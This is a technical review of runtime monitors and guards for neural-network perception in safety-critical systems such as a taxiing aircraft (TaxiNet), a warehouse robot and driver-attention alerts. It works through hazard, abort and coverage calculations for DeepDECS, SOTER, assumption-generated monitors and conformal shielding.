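In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) try to include the consequences of errors in the measure. They calculate the risk of each possible error in each state as the expected future cost, such as from a collision, if the network makes that error now and typical errors afterwards. For a more cautious figure, they average over only the worst outcomes.

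One example is a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. Suppose it leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network estimates the lean at 0.4 radians, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. An estimate of zero is also wrong by 0.2 radians, but it is far riskier because the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

Corso and colleagues used these risks to train networks. When they penalised risky errors more heavily, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 steps out of 500, compared with 234 after ordinary training. In a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, risk-driven training cut the collision risk by up to 37%. Developers could also score a guard by adding up the risk of the errors it lets through.

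Such a score would still have to account for how often the system is in each state. For the unguarded cart with ten moves to go, an error at the edge adds 86 percentage points to the hazard, and an error in the middle adds 16. If errors are weighted by these amounts, guard B scores better than guard A on a test set with equal numbers of pictures from both positions. But a cart that starts in the middle spends about nine in ten of its moves there, so guard A is safer in practice.

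Another approach changes what counts as an error. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, relabels the confusion matrix according to what the planner needs. A car approaching a group of people has to detect that someone is there, but doesn't have to count them. In the chapter's data for objects 11 to 20 metres away, the network detected 66% of individual pedestrians. When at least one pedestrian was present, it reported a pedestrian 78% of the time. Counting errors the second way makes the estimate of the car's safety less pessimistic.

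But the groups have to match the planner's task. If all objects at the same distance are grouped together, detecting a pedestrian behind the car can hide a failure to detect one in front. The chapter therefore also divides the surroundings into segments about as wide as a car.

The same chapter shows that higher recall for pedestrians does not always help a car meet its requirements. A network tuned to miss fewer pedestrians also reports more that do not exist. The car in the example must stop for a pedestrian at a crossing and must not stop otherwise, so the extra false reports cause it to violate the second requirement. Similarly, a guard with high coverage but many false alarms does not always help if unnecessary stops are unsafe.

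The severity of an accident can matter as well as its probability. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a car that overlooks a hazard can have a serious accident if it should be braking hard and a minor one if it should be braking gently. A single hazard probability would not distinguish between the two accidents, so developers may want to set a separate limit on the probability of each.

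### Measuring the system with and without the guard

The most direct way to measure a guard is to run the same scenarios with and without it. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends judging a monitor inside its system and describes simulations that do this, measuring how many dangerous events the monitor prevented and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

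Guerin and colleagues defined three quantities. Safety gain is the hazard the guard removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation the guard prevents. If every error counts as equally dangerous, these are $ec$, $e(1-c)$ and $(1-e)f$. For the TaxiNet guard and heading errors, they come to 10%, 20% and 8% of all images. Developers can also apply the definitions to accidents instead of errors, which can give very different results.

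In one experiment, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, glare and noise in the camera images. Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and rejected about 9% of the correct frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm near the start could eliminate almost all of the driving time in that run.

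Researchers found a similar result with a drone that had to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each proposed site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good site, the drone can be forced to land somewhere worse, and a measure that ignores false alarms does not count this harm.

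### What recent comparisons add

Few published comparisons evaluate the whole system, but their figures can still be informative. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20% of the ordinary test images.

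| Monitor checks | Coverage | False alarm rate | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Brightness and similar image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 38% |

These percentages are calculated from the published safety gains and availability costs. All three monitors caught a similar share of the errors, but the first two did little better than rejecting images at random, and the third was clearly the best on these images.

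The monitor of internal values lost its advantage when the researchers added heavy noise to the images, which raised the network's error rate to 82%. It caught only 6% of the errors, and the error rate among the images it accepted was 89%, higher than with no monitor. The monitor of image properties rejected every image, which is drastic but reasonable when about four in five outputs are wrong.

Rankings can also change with the task. *ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors for robots by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. A monitor called FIPER tied for the best score, 80%, when the robot picked up cubes, but scored 51% when the robot folded cloth, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

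Comparisons based only on dangerous errors are more relevant but need far more data. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored five monitors for a car's object detector, both on all missed objects and on only the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. A decision tree caught 47% of all misses and a simple statistical classifier (naive Bayes) caught 39%. The classifier did better on the dangerous misses, but chance could easily explain the difference. The published percentages correspond to only about 13 such misses, of which the tree caught three and the classifier five.

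Salvi and colleagues favour their own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather, lighting and image quality, because it rarely rejects a good image. It rejected about 3% of images and so reduced availability only slightly, but it caught none of the dangerous misses, so the test gives no evidence that it makes the car safer. Each monitor's safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the hazard of the unguarded network, which is the same for every monitor. In the test on all misses, the totals range from 40% to 47%, so the monitors were probably not all tested on the same images.

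### Choosing by hazard

A developer with a system model can compare candidates by what they do to the vehicle:

1. Set limits on the hazard probability, the probability of an abort and the delay that the guard may cause.
2. List the candidate guards, with several thresholds for each, and include no guard and a simple check on the network's outputs.
3. Run each candidate on a labelled data set. For every true state, record the pass rate and the confusion matrix of the accepted inputs.
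4. Put these figures into the system model and compute the hazard, the aborts and the delay.
5. Discard the candidates that break a limit and choose among the rest, for example by the fewest aborts.
6. Fix the guard and its threshold, repeat the calculation on a second data set and report those results.

The hazard limit has to specify where the system starts. Watson and colleagues express it as $x \cdot b \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ lists the probabilities of the starting states, $b$ lists the hazard from each of them and $\varepsilon$ is the highest hazard an expert will accept. With a limit of 5% over ten moves, guard A is acceptable if the cart has at most a 6% probability of starting at an edge. Guards B and C exceed the limit wherever the cart starts.

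A guard adds delay because the check itself takes time and because the system must take another picture when a check fails. The running times listed in *ReAP* range from 10 milliseconds for one part of its own monitor to 776 milliseconds for a rival, while the robot's control network takes 67 milliseconds. If checks fail independently, the system needs $1/\beta$ pictures on average for each accepted one, which is 1.27 for a TaxiNet aircraft pointing straight and 1.05 for one pointing left.

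The TaxiNet tables allow a small trial of steps 3 and 4, comparing the published guard with the variant that acts on a failed check only if the reported heading is "left". The variant's position probabilities are unpublished, so each of its hazards is given as a range between two values, one calculated with the position table for all images and the other with the table for accepted images.

| | No guard | Published guard | "Left" reports only |
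|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 100% | 82.1% | 91.1% |
| Heading coverage | 0% | 34.3% | 26.6% |
| Heading accuracy after filtering | 70.0% | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| Heading violation within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% | 0.28–0.33% |
| Off the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.39% | 0.42–0.47% |

The variant catches fewer errors but gives a lower heading hazard, because the dangerous right turns mostly follow false reports of "left". It is slightly worse at keeping the aircraft on the taxiway, since it accepts more images in which an aircraft pointing right appears to be straight. If it is important to reject few images, the variant looks like the better choice, though longer runs could change the ranking.

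This result needs confirmation on new images, because the idea for the variant came from the same tables that show it performing well. The resulting bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 20 guards each have a true coverage of 34%, and a developer measures each on 300 errors. If chance affects each measurement independently, the best guard will appear to catch about 39%. A second data set removes this bias, as long as the developer does not choose again after seeing the results.

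The second set must also be properly separate from the first. Neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same picture in both sets. Advani and colleagues kept related frames together when they trained their monitors, chose every threshold on training data and used the validation data only for the final results. Dario and colleagues divided their training images by runway for the same reason. The equivalent for TaxiNet would be to use images from different taxiing runs to mine the rules, choose the support threshold and report the hazard.

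## What the system does when a check fails

When an image fails TaxiNet's check, the system reads the camera again, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that aborts would be very rare and took this as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works. Their calculation assumes that each image is independent of the others, and this assumption affects the abort calculation far more than it affects any other part of the model.

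### Ten failures in a row

The check rejects 17.9% of images. If successive readings are independent, the probability of ten failures in a row is

$$0.179^{10} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 3 in 100 million. Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that a failed image is followed by another failure 90% of the time. The first image still fails with a probability of 17.9%, but the next nine failures are much more likely:

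$$0.179 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.069$$

The probability of an abort is now about 7%, two million times higher than before, although the first image is just as likely to pass.

| Failures in a row | Independent readings | 90% of failures followed by another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 0.57% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 0.0000034% | 6.9% |

These probabilities apply each time the aircraft needs a new estimate, so over ten moves the probability of at least one abort is about 3 in 10 million with independent readings and about one half in the illustration. A pass rate measured on separate test images cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

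### Why the next picture is likely to fail too

TaxiNet's check depends only on the image. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart from a slowly moving aircraft are nearly identical, so they produce similar neuron values and will often match the same rule. A second reading is therefore most useful when the cause of the failure passes quickly, as with a flash of glare or a corrupted frame.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that repeated failures could indicate a serious sensor fault or bad weather. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the independence assumption. If failures were independent, ten in a row would be bad luck, not evidence of a problem with the camera or the weather.

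The 90% figure is invented, and the TaxiNet analysis does not measure the real one. Developers could get it from recorded taxiing runs by counting how often a failed frame follows another failed frame. Adding it to the model would be easy, because the program already counts consecutive failures and could use a lower pass rate when the count is above zero.

Dependence also weakens the guard because repeated attempts let through hard scenes that the check first rejected. Suppose that 80% of scenes are easy and 20% are hard. In easy scenes, 95% of images pass the check, and the network is wrong on 20% of those that pass. In hard scenes, only 30% of images pass, and the network is wrong on 60% of those. On a test set with one image per scene, 82% of images pass, and the network is wrong on 23% of those.

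The working system makes up to ten attempts per scene to get an accepted image, and it succeeds in 97% of the hard scenes, even if the attempts within a scene are independent. Hard scenes then supply about 20% of the estimates that reach the controller, compared with 7% of the accepted test images, and the error rate rises from 23% to 28%. The perception abstraction for accepted images would therefore overstate accuracy, because it assigns the same accuracy to an image accepted on the eighth attempt as to one accepted on the first.

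### What waiting costs

Repeating a reading takes no time in the TaxiNet model, but a real aircraft keeps rolling unless something stops it. Suppose it taxis at 5 metres per second, takes ten pictures per second and points 20 degrees away from the centre line. Ten consecutive failures last one second, during which the aircraft drifts 1.7 metres sideways, more than half the width of a band in the model.

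Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the aircraft was from the centre line when the failures began. From 2 metres away, it would take about 3.5 seconds to reach the 8-metre limit, but from 7 metres it would take 0.6 seconds and leave the taxiway before the tenth failure triggered an abort. A fixed limit of ten attempts is therefore too high near the edge, and may be lower than necessary near the centre. Slowing down at the first failure would help in both places, and Păsăreanu and colleagues mention deceleration as one possible response.

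Raising the limit would reduce the number of aborts but extend the time without an estimate. In the illustration with 90% persistence, allowing twenty attempts instead of ten would cut the abort probability from 7% to 2.4%, but the system could move without an estimate for up to another second.

### Whether the fallback is safe

Run-time assurance offers a stricter way to decide when to hand over control. It lets a system use a component that nobody has proved safe by monitoring the result and switching to a trusted component before harm can occur. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions for this in a programming framework for robots.

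Their design has an advanced controller, which performs well but may be unsafe, and a safe controller, which is slower or more cautious. A decision module examines the system's state every $\Delta$ seconds and chooses between the two controllers. The design keeps the system inside a defined set of safe states if it meets these conditions:

- From every safe state, the safe controller must be able to keep the system safe indefinitely.
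- The decision module must switch to the safe controller if any possible sequence of commands could make the system unsafe within $2\Delta$.
- Control may return to the advanced controller only from an inner region where no sequence of commands could make the system unsafe within $2\Delta$.

The look-ahead is $2\Delta$ because the module checks only once every $\Delta$. Suppose it looked ahead by $\Delta$ and the system could become unsafe in $1.1\Delta$. The module would leave the advanced controller in charge, and by the next check only $0.1\Delta$ would remain, which may be too little time for the safe controller to act. With a look-ahead of $2\Delta$, at least $\Delta$ remains. A longer interval forces the system to switch further from danger. Shortening it gives the advanced controller more time in charge, but the system may then switch back and forth more often.

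Desai and colleagues tested the design on a surveillance drone. A standard autopilot overshot its route at high speed and hit obstacles. The protected software kept the drone safe in simulation and on real hardware, even when the researchers introduced faults into the advanced controller.

TaxiNet's abort rule does not yet meet the first condition, because the model contains no fallback. An abort simply ends the run, and the calculation counts the aircraft as safe from then on. The full hazard probability is

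$$P(\text{unsafe before an abort}) + P(\text{abort}) \times P(\text{unsafe after the abort})$$

If aborts are as rare as 3 in 10 million runs, the second term adds almost nothing to the hazard probability. If half of the runs end in an abort and the pilot fails to save the aircraft in 5% of those, it adds 2.5 percentage points. Without this term, a guard that rejected every image would be useless but would have a calculated hazard probability of zero.

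A taxiing aircraft has an unusually good fallback, because it can brake to a halt. A stationary aircraft will not leave the taxiway, though it may block other traffic. A drone in the air or a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally simple option. Handing control to a person takes time, and the person may not be paying attention.

A perception failure adds a difficulty that the drone did not face. Desai and colleagues assume that the decision module receives estimates of the system's state that are accurate to within known bounds. When TaxiNet's check fails, the estimate is in doubt, so the system may no longer have a reliable measure of its distance from the edge. The fallback therefore needs another source of information, such as satellite positioning or the pilot's view through the window. Without one, the system can only start from its last accepted estimate and allow for the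 furthest the aircraft could have moved since. That estimate is also unreliable, because TaxiNet puts the aircraft in the wrong position band in about a third of accepted images.

### Giving the check's result to the controller

In the TaxiNet system, a failed check has the same consequence whatever the network reported. In DeepDECS, the method that Calinescu and colleagues developed, the controller receives both the network's report and the check's result, and it can respond differently to each combination. The variant of TaxiNet's guard that rejects an image only if the reported heading is "left" also takes the network's report into account, but in a more limited way.

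The method needs a trained network, a representative test set, a list of requirements and a Markov chain that describes how the system would behave with perfect perception. It then works as follows:

1. Run $n$ checks on every test input and sort the inputs by their results. Each check can pass or fail, so there are $2^n$ groups.
2. Build a separate confusion matrix for each group.
3. Extend the Markov chain so that its state includes the network's report and the check results as well as the true situation. The controller's choices may depend on the report and the results but not on the truth, which it cannot observe.
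4. Search for controllers that meet the requirements and offer the best trade-offs between the system's goals.

The third step uses the probability that an input of true class $k$ produces the report $\hat{k}$ and the combination of check results $v$:

$$p_{k\hat{k}v} = \frac{C_v[k,\hat{k}]}{\text{number of test inputs of class } k}$$

Here $C_v$ is the confusion matrix for the group with results $v$. For each true class, these probabilities add up to 1 across all reports and groups. They therefore include the pass rate for each class, which the TaxiNet model replaced with a single average.

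The search in the fourth step usually produces several controllers, because the goals conflict. A controller belongs to the Pareto front if no other controller does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The designer then picks one controller from the front.

### The robot in the warehouse

In the first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints. At each waypoint, another moving machine is present 80% of the time, and when it is present, the robot is on a collision course 25% of the time. A neural network outputs "collision" or "clear" based on the other machine's relative position, speed, direction and rate of turn, and the controller either sends the robot on or makes it wait. The trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 seconds, and a collision adds 2.57 seconds. Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions cause damage and delay but are not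 catastrophic.

The confidence check passed 28,843 of the 49,000 test inputs. Its two confusion matrices, given earlier with the confidence check, show how much a "clear" report is worth in each group. The test set contains 5,621 collision courses and 43,379 safe ones, so only 11% of its inputs are collision courses. The calculation therefore takes the error rates from the test set and the 25% from the robot's actual task. For a "clear" report that passes the check, the probability that it is wrong is

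$$\frac{0.25 \times \frac{180}{5621}}{0.25 \times \frac{180}{5621} + 0.75 \times \frac{25095}{43379}} = \frac{0.0080}{0.4419} = 1.8\%$$

The same calculation for the other combinations gives this table:

| Network's report | Check | How often | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | passed | 44.2% | 1.8% |
| Clear | failed | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Collision | failed | 27.0% | 45.9% |
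| Collision | passed | 12.4% | 82.4% |

Without the check, the controller would have only the overall accuracy of each report to use. A "clear" report is wrong 3.9% of the time, and a "collision" report is right 57% of the time. The check separates each kind of report into more reliable and less reliable cases. A failed check means a collision is more likely after a "clear" report and less likely after a "collision" report, and a rule that treats all failures alike ignores this difference.

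The published worked example does not follow the method's formula. It divides each count by its class's total within the group instead of the class's total in the whole test set. For collision courses, this gives probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 for inputs that pass and 0.89 and 0.11 for those that fail, which add up to 2. The formula gives 0.41, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.06, which add up to 1. The example also prints 242 where the matrix has 180. These errors are probably only in the example, because a model checker would normally reject a Markov chain whose probabilities add up to 2.

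### What the check buys the robot

The robot's model is small enough to solve by hand. When the other machine is present, let $a$ be the probability that the robot sets off on a collision course and $w$ the probability that it waits. After a wait, the model draws a completely new situation, so

$$P(\text{collision}) = \frac{0.8a}{1-0.8w}, \qquad \text{average number of waits} = \frac{0.8w}{1-0.8w}$$

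A controller that always follows the network's output waits after every "collision" report and proceeds after every "clear" one. This gives $a = 0.024$ and $w = 0.394$, so the collision probability is 2.8% and the average trip takes 12.3 seconds. With a controller that never waits, the average trip takes 10.5 seconds, but 20% of trips have a collision, which violates the requirement that at least 90% be collision-free.

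Other controllers wait only some of the time after a given report. Choosing the best of them for three collision limits gives these average trip times:

| Highest collision probability allowed | Best controller without the check | Best controller with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 s | 11.3 s |
| 2.8% | 12.3 s | 12.3 s |
| 1.2% | 22.6 s | 14.0 s |

At the 10% limit, the check saves about a fifth of the waiting time. The robot always waits after a "collision" report that passed, but it can risk proceeding more often after one that failed. At 2.8%, the check makes no difference because the best policy is to obey the network whatever the check's result. At 1.2%, it makes a large difference. Without the check, the robot cannot tell good "clear" reports from doubtful ones, so it has to wait after a random 83% of them. With the check, it waits only after the "clear" reports that failed.

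The hand calculation counts a collision only if the other machine is present. The program printed in the paper starts with the robot already marked as being on a collision course, so it would count the 20% of trips with no other machine as collisions, and no controller could meet the 90% requirement. This looks like a mistake made when the numbers of the two classes were swapped. The preprint, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), numbers them the other way round.

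Drawing a new outcome after each wait relies on the same independence assumption as the TaxiNet model. The assumption is easier to defend here because the other machine moves during the 5 seconds. But if that machine tends to stay nearby, or if the network has trouble with that particular machine, waiting will help less than the model predicts.

### Alerting a distracted driver

The second case study concerns the fallback in a car with conditional automation, where the driver may stop steering but must be ready to take over. A network uses measurements of the driver and the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can respond with any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration, which gives eight options, including no alert.

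The driver needs enough alerts to be prepared, but too many are a nuisance. Calinescu and colleagues scored the risk from an unprepared driver and the nuisance from alerts. They limited the expected totals over a 45-minute drive to 100 for risk and 6,000 for nuisance, and searched within those limits for controllers that kept both scores as low as possible.

In each case study, the researchers compared four set-ups: no check, the confidence check, the local robustness check, and both checks. They also computed the Pareto front for perfect perception, which no controller that relies on the network can beat. If even perfect perception cannot meet the requirements, a better network or guard will not help.

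The preprint gives the average distance from each point on the perfect-perception front to the nearest controller found in each set-up, so smaller numbers are better:

| Set-up | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.20 | 300.16 |
| Confidence check | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness check | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both checks | 0.11 | 40.78 |

The first check brings most of the improvement. For the driver alerts, the confidence check alone cuts the distance by 84%, and adding the robustness check cuts the remaining distance by 16%. Which check works better alone depends on the system, although the gap is small for the robot. The robot figures come from a version of the task that required only 75% of trips to be free of collisions, but the 2024 paper reports the same order.

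The distances do not measure how much safer the driver becomes. Values as large as 300 suggest that the researchers calculated them in the original units of risk and nuisance. If so, nuisance dominates the distances because its scale is sixty times as large, and the checks may mostly have reduced unnecessary alerts.

The returns diminish partly because the two checks overlap. In both case studies, every input that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check, so the two checks produced three groups instead of four. A guard that required both passes would have behaved the same as one using only the robustness check, and a guard that accepted either pass would have behaved the same as one using only the confidence check. A DeepDECS controller can still benefit from both checks, because it can respond differently to inputs that pass both, only one or neither.

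Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers assuming that the network is always right. These controllers performed differently than predicted in both case studies. For the robot, only two of them were predicted to meet the 90% requirement, and for the driver alerts, none met both limits.

Calinescu and colleagues tested each robot controller on 300 simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 waypoints. The measured times and collision rates came closer to the predictions as the journeys got longer. This is good evidence that the calculations are correct, but weaker evidence that the predictions would hold in a real warehouse, because the same simulator had produced the network's training and test data.

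Developers find the controllers once, before deployment, which took less than an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on five processors for the driver alerts. The checks must run on every input and took between 0.2 milliseconds for the confidence check alone and 110.2 milliseconds for both checks on the driver network. The longer time is acceptable for driver alerts because the United Nations regulation that inspired the system allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. It would be too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each.

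### Why another check cannot worsen the best controller

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available DeepDECS controller worse. Any controller designed for the existing checks can still be used after a new one is added, if it responds the same way whether the new check passes or fails. The system then behaves exactly as it did before, so every outcome that was possible without the new check is still possible with it.

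If the controller responds the same way whether the confidence check passes or fails, the robot behaves as it would without the check. The network reported 180 collision courses as clear when the check passed and 353 when it failed. The total, 533, is the same as in the confusion matrix without the check.

The result holds even for a check that passes every wrong output and fails every correct one. The test data would reveal this pattern, and the controller would learn to trust the network only when the check fails. Calinescu and colleagues compare such a check to a weather forecast that always predicts rain on dry days and dry weather on rainy ones, which is useful to anyone who knows its record. If a check gives random results, the controller can disregard it.

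### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the probabilities in the model are exact, but developers have to estimate them from test data. Each new check doubles the number of possible groups, so each group contains fewer examples. Five checks would divide the 533 missed collisions among up to 32 groups, or about 17 per group if they were spread evenly.

With so few examples, a useless check can look informative. Suppose a check passes half of all inputs at random, and one group contains 20 missed collisions. About a quarter of the time, the check will split them 13 to 7 or more unevenly. The search would treat this chance difference as real and might choose a controller that takes more risks after a pass. In operation, that controller could do worse than one designed without the check.

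The proof also concerns the best possible controller, which the search may not find. For the robot, the researchers tried waiting probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This grid included every controller they had tried without the extra check, so adding the check could not worsen the result. The driver alerts needed a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines promising controllers. With both checks, a controller assigns one of eight responses to each pairing of three reports with four combinations of check results. That makes about 69 billion possible controllers, of which the algorithm evaluated up to 200,000. It found slightly better controllers with both checks, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would.

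The theorem also omits two practical drawbacks of checks. A slow check delays every decision, even if the controller ignores its result. Some checks, such as the Lipschitz test, usually require developers to retrain the network, which may make it less accurate.

Finally, the controller suits only the conditions that the test data represent. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that has to work in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a self-adaptive version of DeepDECS that computes new controllers during operation.

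### Why a fixed rule has no such protection

The theorem does not apply to a system that rejects every failed input and tries again, because such a system cannot ignore its check. For example, a fixed rule could make the robot go only after a "clear" report that passed the check and wait in every other case. With the real confidence check, this rule matches the best controller for the 1.2% limit, so it works well if collisions must be very rare. If a 10% collision probability is acceptable, the rule is needlessly slow, taking 14.0 seconds per trip instead of 11.3.

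If the check's results were reversed, so that it passed the inputs it used to fail, a DeepDECS controller would reverse its responses and perform exactly as before. The fixed rule would let the robot proceed only after the doubtful "clear" reports. The robot would wait more often than one with no check, and its average trip would take 20.1 seconds instead of 12.3. Its collision probability would also be higher, at 3.8% instead of 2.8%.

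A check can help on average but do harm in a particular state. TaxiNet's guard makes position reports more accurate overall, but for an aircraft slightly to the right of the centre line it lowers their accuracy from 65.8% to 62.8%. The fixed rule still applies the check there. A controller that used the check's result as information would not know the aircraft's true position, so it could not switch the check off in that state. But it could respond to a failed check differently depending on the position TaxiNet reported, and the search would choose that response by its effect on the hazard.

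## Guards derived from the system's safety requirement

The checks described so far examine the network for signs that its output may be wrong. A guard can also use the system's safety requirement to determine which outputs would endanger the vehicle. Such a guard can ignore errors that do not change the controller's command, and stop a dangerous output even if the network is confident and locally robust.

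### Working out what the network may report

Păsăreanu and colleagues took this route for the taxiing aircraft in their paper on assumption generation. Their method leaves out the camera and the network. It models only the controller and the aircraft's movement, lets the network report anything at any time, and computes which sequences of reports keep the aircraft safe:

1. Combine the controller and the movement rules with the safety requirement, so that leaving the taxiway or breaking the heading limit leads to an error state.
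2. Work backwards from the error state and mark every situation in which no later report could prevent a violation.
3. Hide whatever the monitor cannot observe, and group the situations that it then cannot tell apart. If a sequence of reports could lead to an error in any of them, count the sequence as an error.
4. Remove the error sequences. Those that remain form the weakest assumption.

"Weakest" means the assumption forbids no more than necessary, given what the monitor can observe. During operation, the monitor follows the network's reports and aborts at the first one the assumption does not allow.

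### A monitor with seven states

The smallest published version has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. The network can make nine different reports, but the controller has only three commands, so the monitor needs to know only which command a report would cause. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. Following the published rules gives this table, in which "abort" marks a command that would cause a violation:

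| Aircraft's state in the monitor | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Centre, straight | Left, pointing left | Right, pointing right |
| Left, pointing left | abort | abort | Left, straight |
| Left, straight | Left, straight | abort | Centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | Right, pointing right | Centre, straight | abort |
| Right, pointing right | abort | Right, straight | abort |
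| Right, straight | Right, straight | Centre, pointing left | abort |
| Centre, pointing left | Left, pointing left | abort | Centre, straight |

Suppose the network's first report is "centre, pointing left", which is wrong. The controller turns right, and the aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right. The monitor allows this mistake because a left turn can still correct it. If the network repeats the report, a second right turn would exceed the heading limit, so the monitor aborts before the controller acts. If the network instead reports "right, straight", the reported heading is wrong, but the controller turns left as it should and the monitor does not intervene.

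In this model, the monitor never rejects a correct report, because correct reports never lead to a violation. It also stays small when the bands are narrower. With 101 positions, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model of controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but the monitor has 301 states. A laptop generated this monitor in 82 seconds.

### What the monitor can work out from reports alone

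The monitor receives the network's reports but not the aircraft's true state. In this model, the starting point is fixed and each command has exactly one outcome, so the monitor can calculate the true state from the commands given so far. Navigators call this method dead reckoning. The monitor's seven states match the seven safe states that the aircraft can reach.

The guarantee is therefore absolute within the model, and PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either safety requirement there. But the guarantee holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. A real aircraft that did so would not need the camera, because the controller could steer by the position the monitor calculates.

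When movement is uncertain, the monitor has to allow for several possible states. If wind can turn a "go straight" command into a turn to either side, then after one such command from the start, the aircraft could be centred and straight, left and pointing left, or right and pointing right. Each of the three commands would cause a violation in at least one of these states, so the monitor would have to abort at the next report, whatever it was. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that, for some systems, no assumption about the reports alone can ensure safety.

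A second sensor, such as satellite positioning, could supply the true state and make the monitor less restrictive. Developers can also use the true state in testing, when they know it. For an aircraft that is right of the line and pointing right, three of the nine possible reports are acceptable. The probabilities in the paper's PRISM code imply that, in this state, TaxiNet reports both position and heading correctly 31% of the time but gives an acceptable report 74% of the time. Boeing is using such specifications to help define requirements for the network.

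### How often the monitor aborts

In the model, the monitor turns every violation into an abort. Each state in the table has at least one safe command, so the monitor aborts only when the next command would cause a violation. The probability of an abort within a given number of moves therefore equals the hazard probability of the same system without the monitor. Calculating it by hand from the published probabilities gives these values:

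| Moves | Probability of an abort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 49% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues found that this probability approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

The wide bands probably cause many of these aborts. In the five-position model, the total hazard without a guard is 17.5% over ten moves, so the matching monitor would abort in 17.5% of runs. The two models are only roughly comparable, because a sideways move covers about 5.3 metres in the three-position model and 3.2 metres in the five-position one.

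### Replacing one estimate with a set

Conformal shielding allows for uncertain movement and does not depend on dead reckoning. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. The controller may use only commands that are acceptable for every state in the set.

The sets come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled images kept out of training. For a chosen miss rate $\alpha$, the standard procedure is:

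1. For each of the $n$ calibration images, compute the score $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true state.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $q$.
3. For each new image, include every state to which the network gives a probability of at least $1 - q$.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It is therefore no higher than $q$ with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, which gives the guarantee

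$$\Pr[\text{true state} \in \text{set}] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The experiment used 15% of its 5,500 images, or 825, for calibration. The procedure sets the threshold at the 785th score for a 95% guarantee and at the 822nd for a 99.5% guarantee, so the stricter threshold depends on a handful of the hardest images.

The guarantee is an average over all images, so the sets can be much less reliable for a particular state. With fifteen equally common states, the sets could contain the true state 95% of the time overall but only 25% of the time when the system is in one of those states.

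### From sets to allowed commands

The shield first determines which commands are acceptable in each true state. For each command, it calculates the probability of a violation within the next five moves, assuming that later commands are chosen to minimize this probability and that perception is perfect from then on. The command is acceptable if the probability is at most a chosen limit, $\lambda$.

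The seven-state table shows how the shield combines the states in a set. Suppose, for simplicity, that the shield allows any command that does not cause an immediate violation. If the set contains "centre, straight" and "centre, pointing right", the shield blocks only the right turn. Adding "centre, pointing left" blocks the left turn as well, which leaves "go straight". If the set contains "left, pointing left" and "right, pointing right", no command is acceptable for both, so the system needs a fallback, which the model does not include.

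### The guarantee over many steps

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the hazard over $n'$ moves:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe within } n' \text{ moves}] \le 1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}$$

The proof applies only if perception is perfect, the starting state has an allowed command and the system cannot reach a stuck state. The limit is also weak for the values of $\lambda$ in the experiment. With the strictest value, 0.1, the limit is 65% for ten moves and 96% for thirty. Keeping it below 5% for thirty moves would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0017. The general formula cannot be tightened, because the hazard equals the limit in an example system from Scarbro and colleagues.

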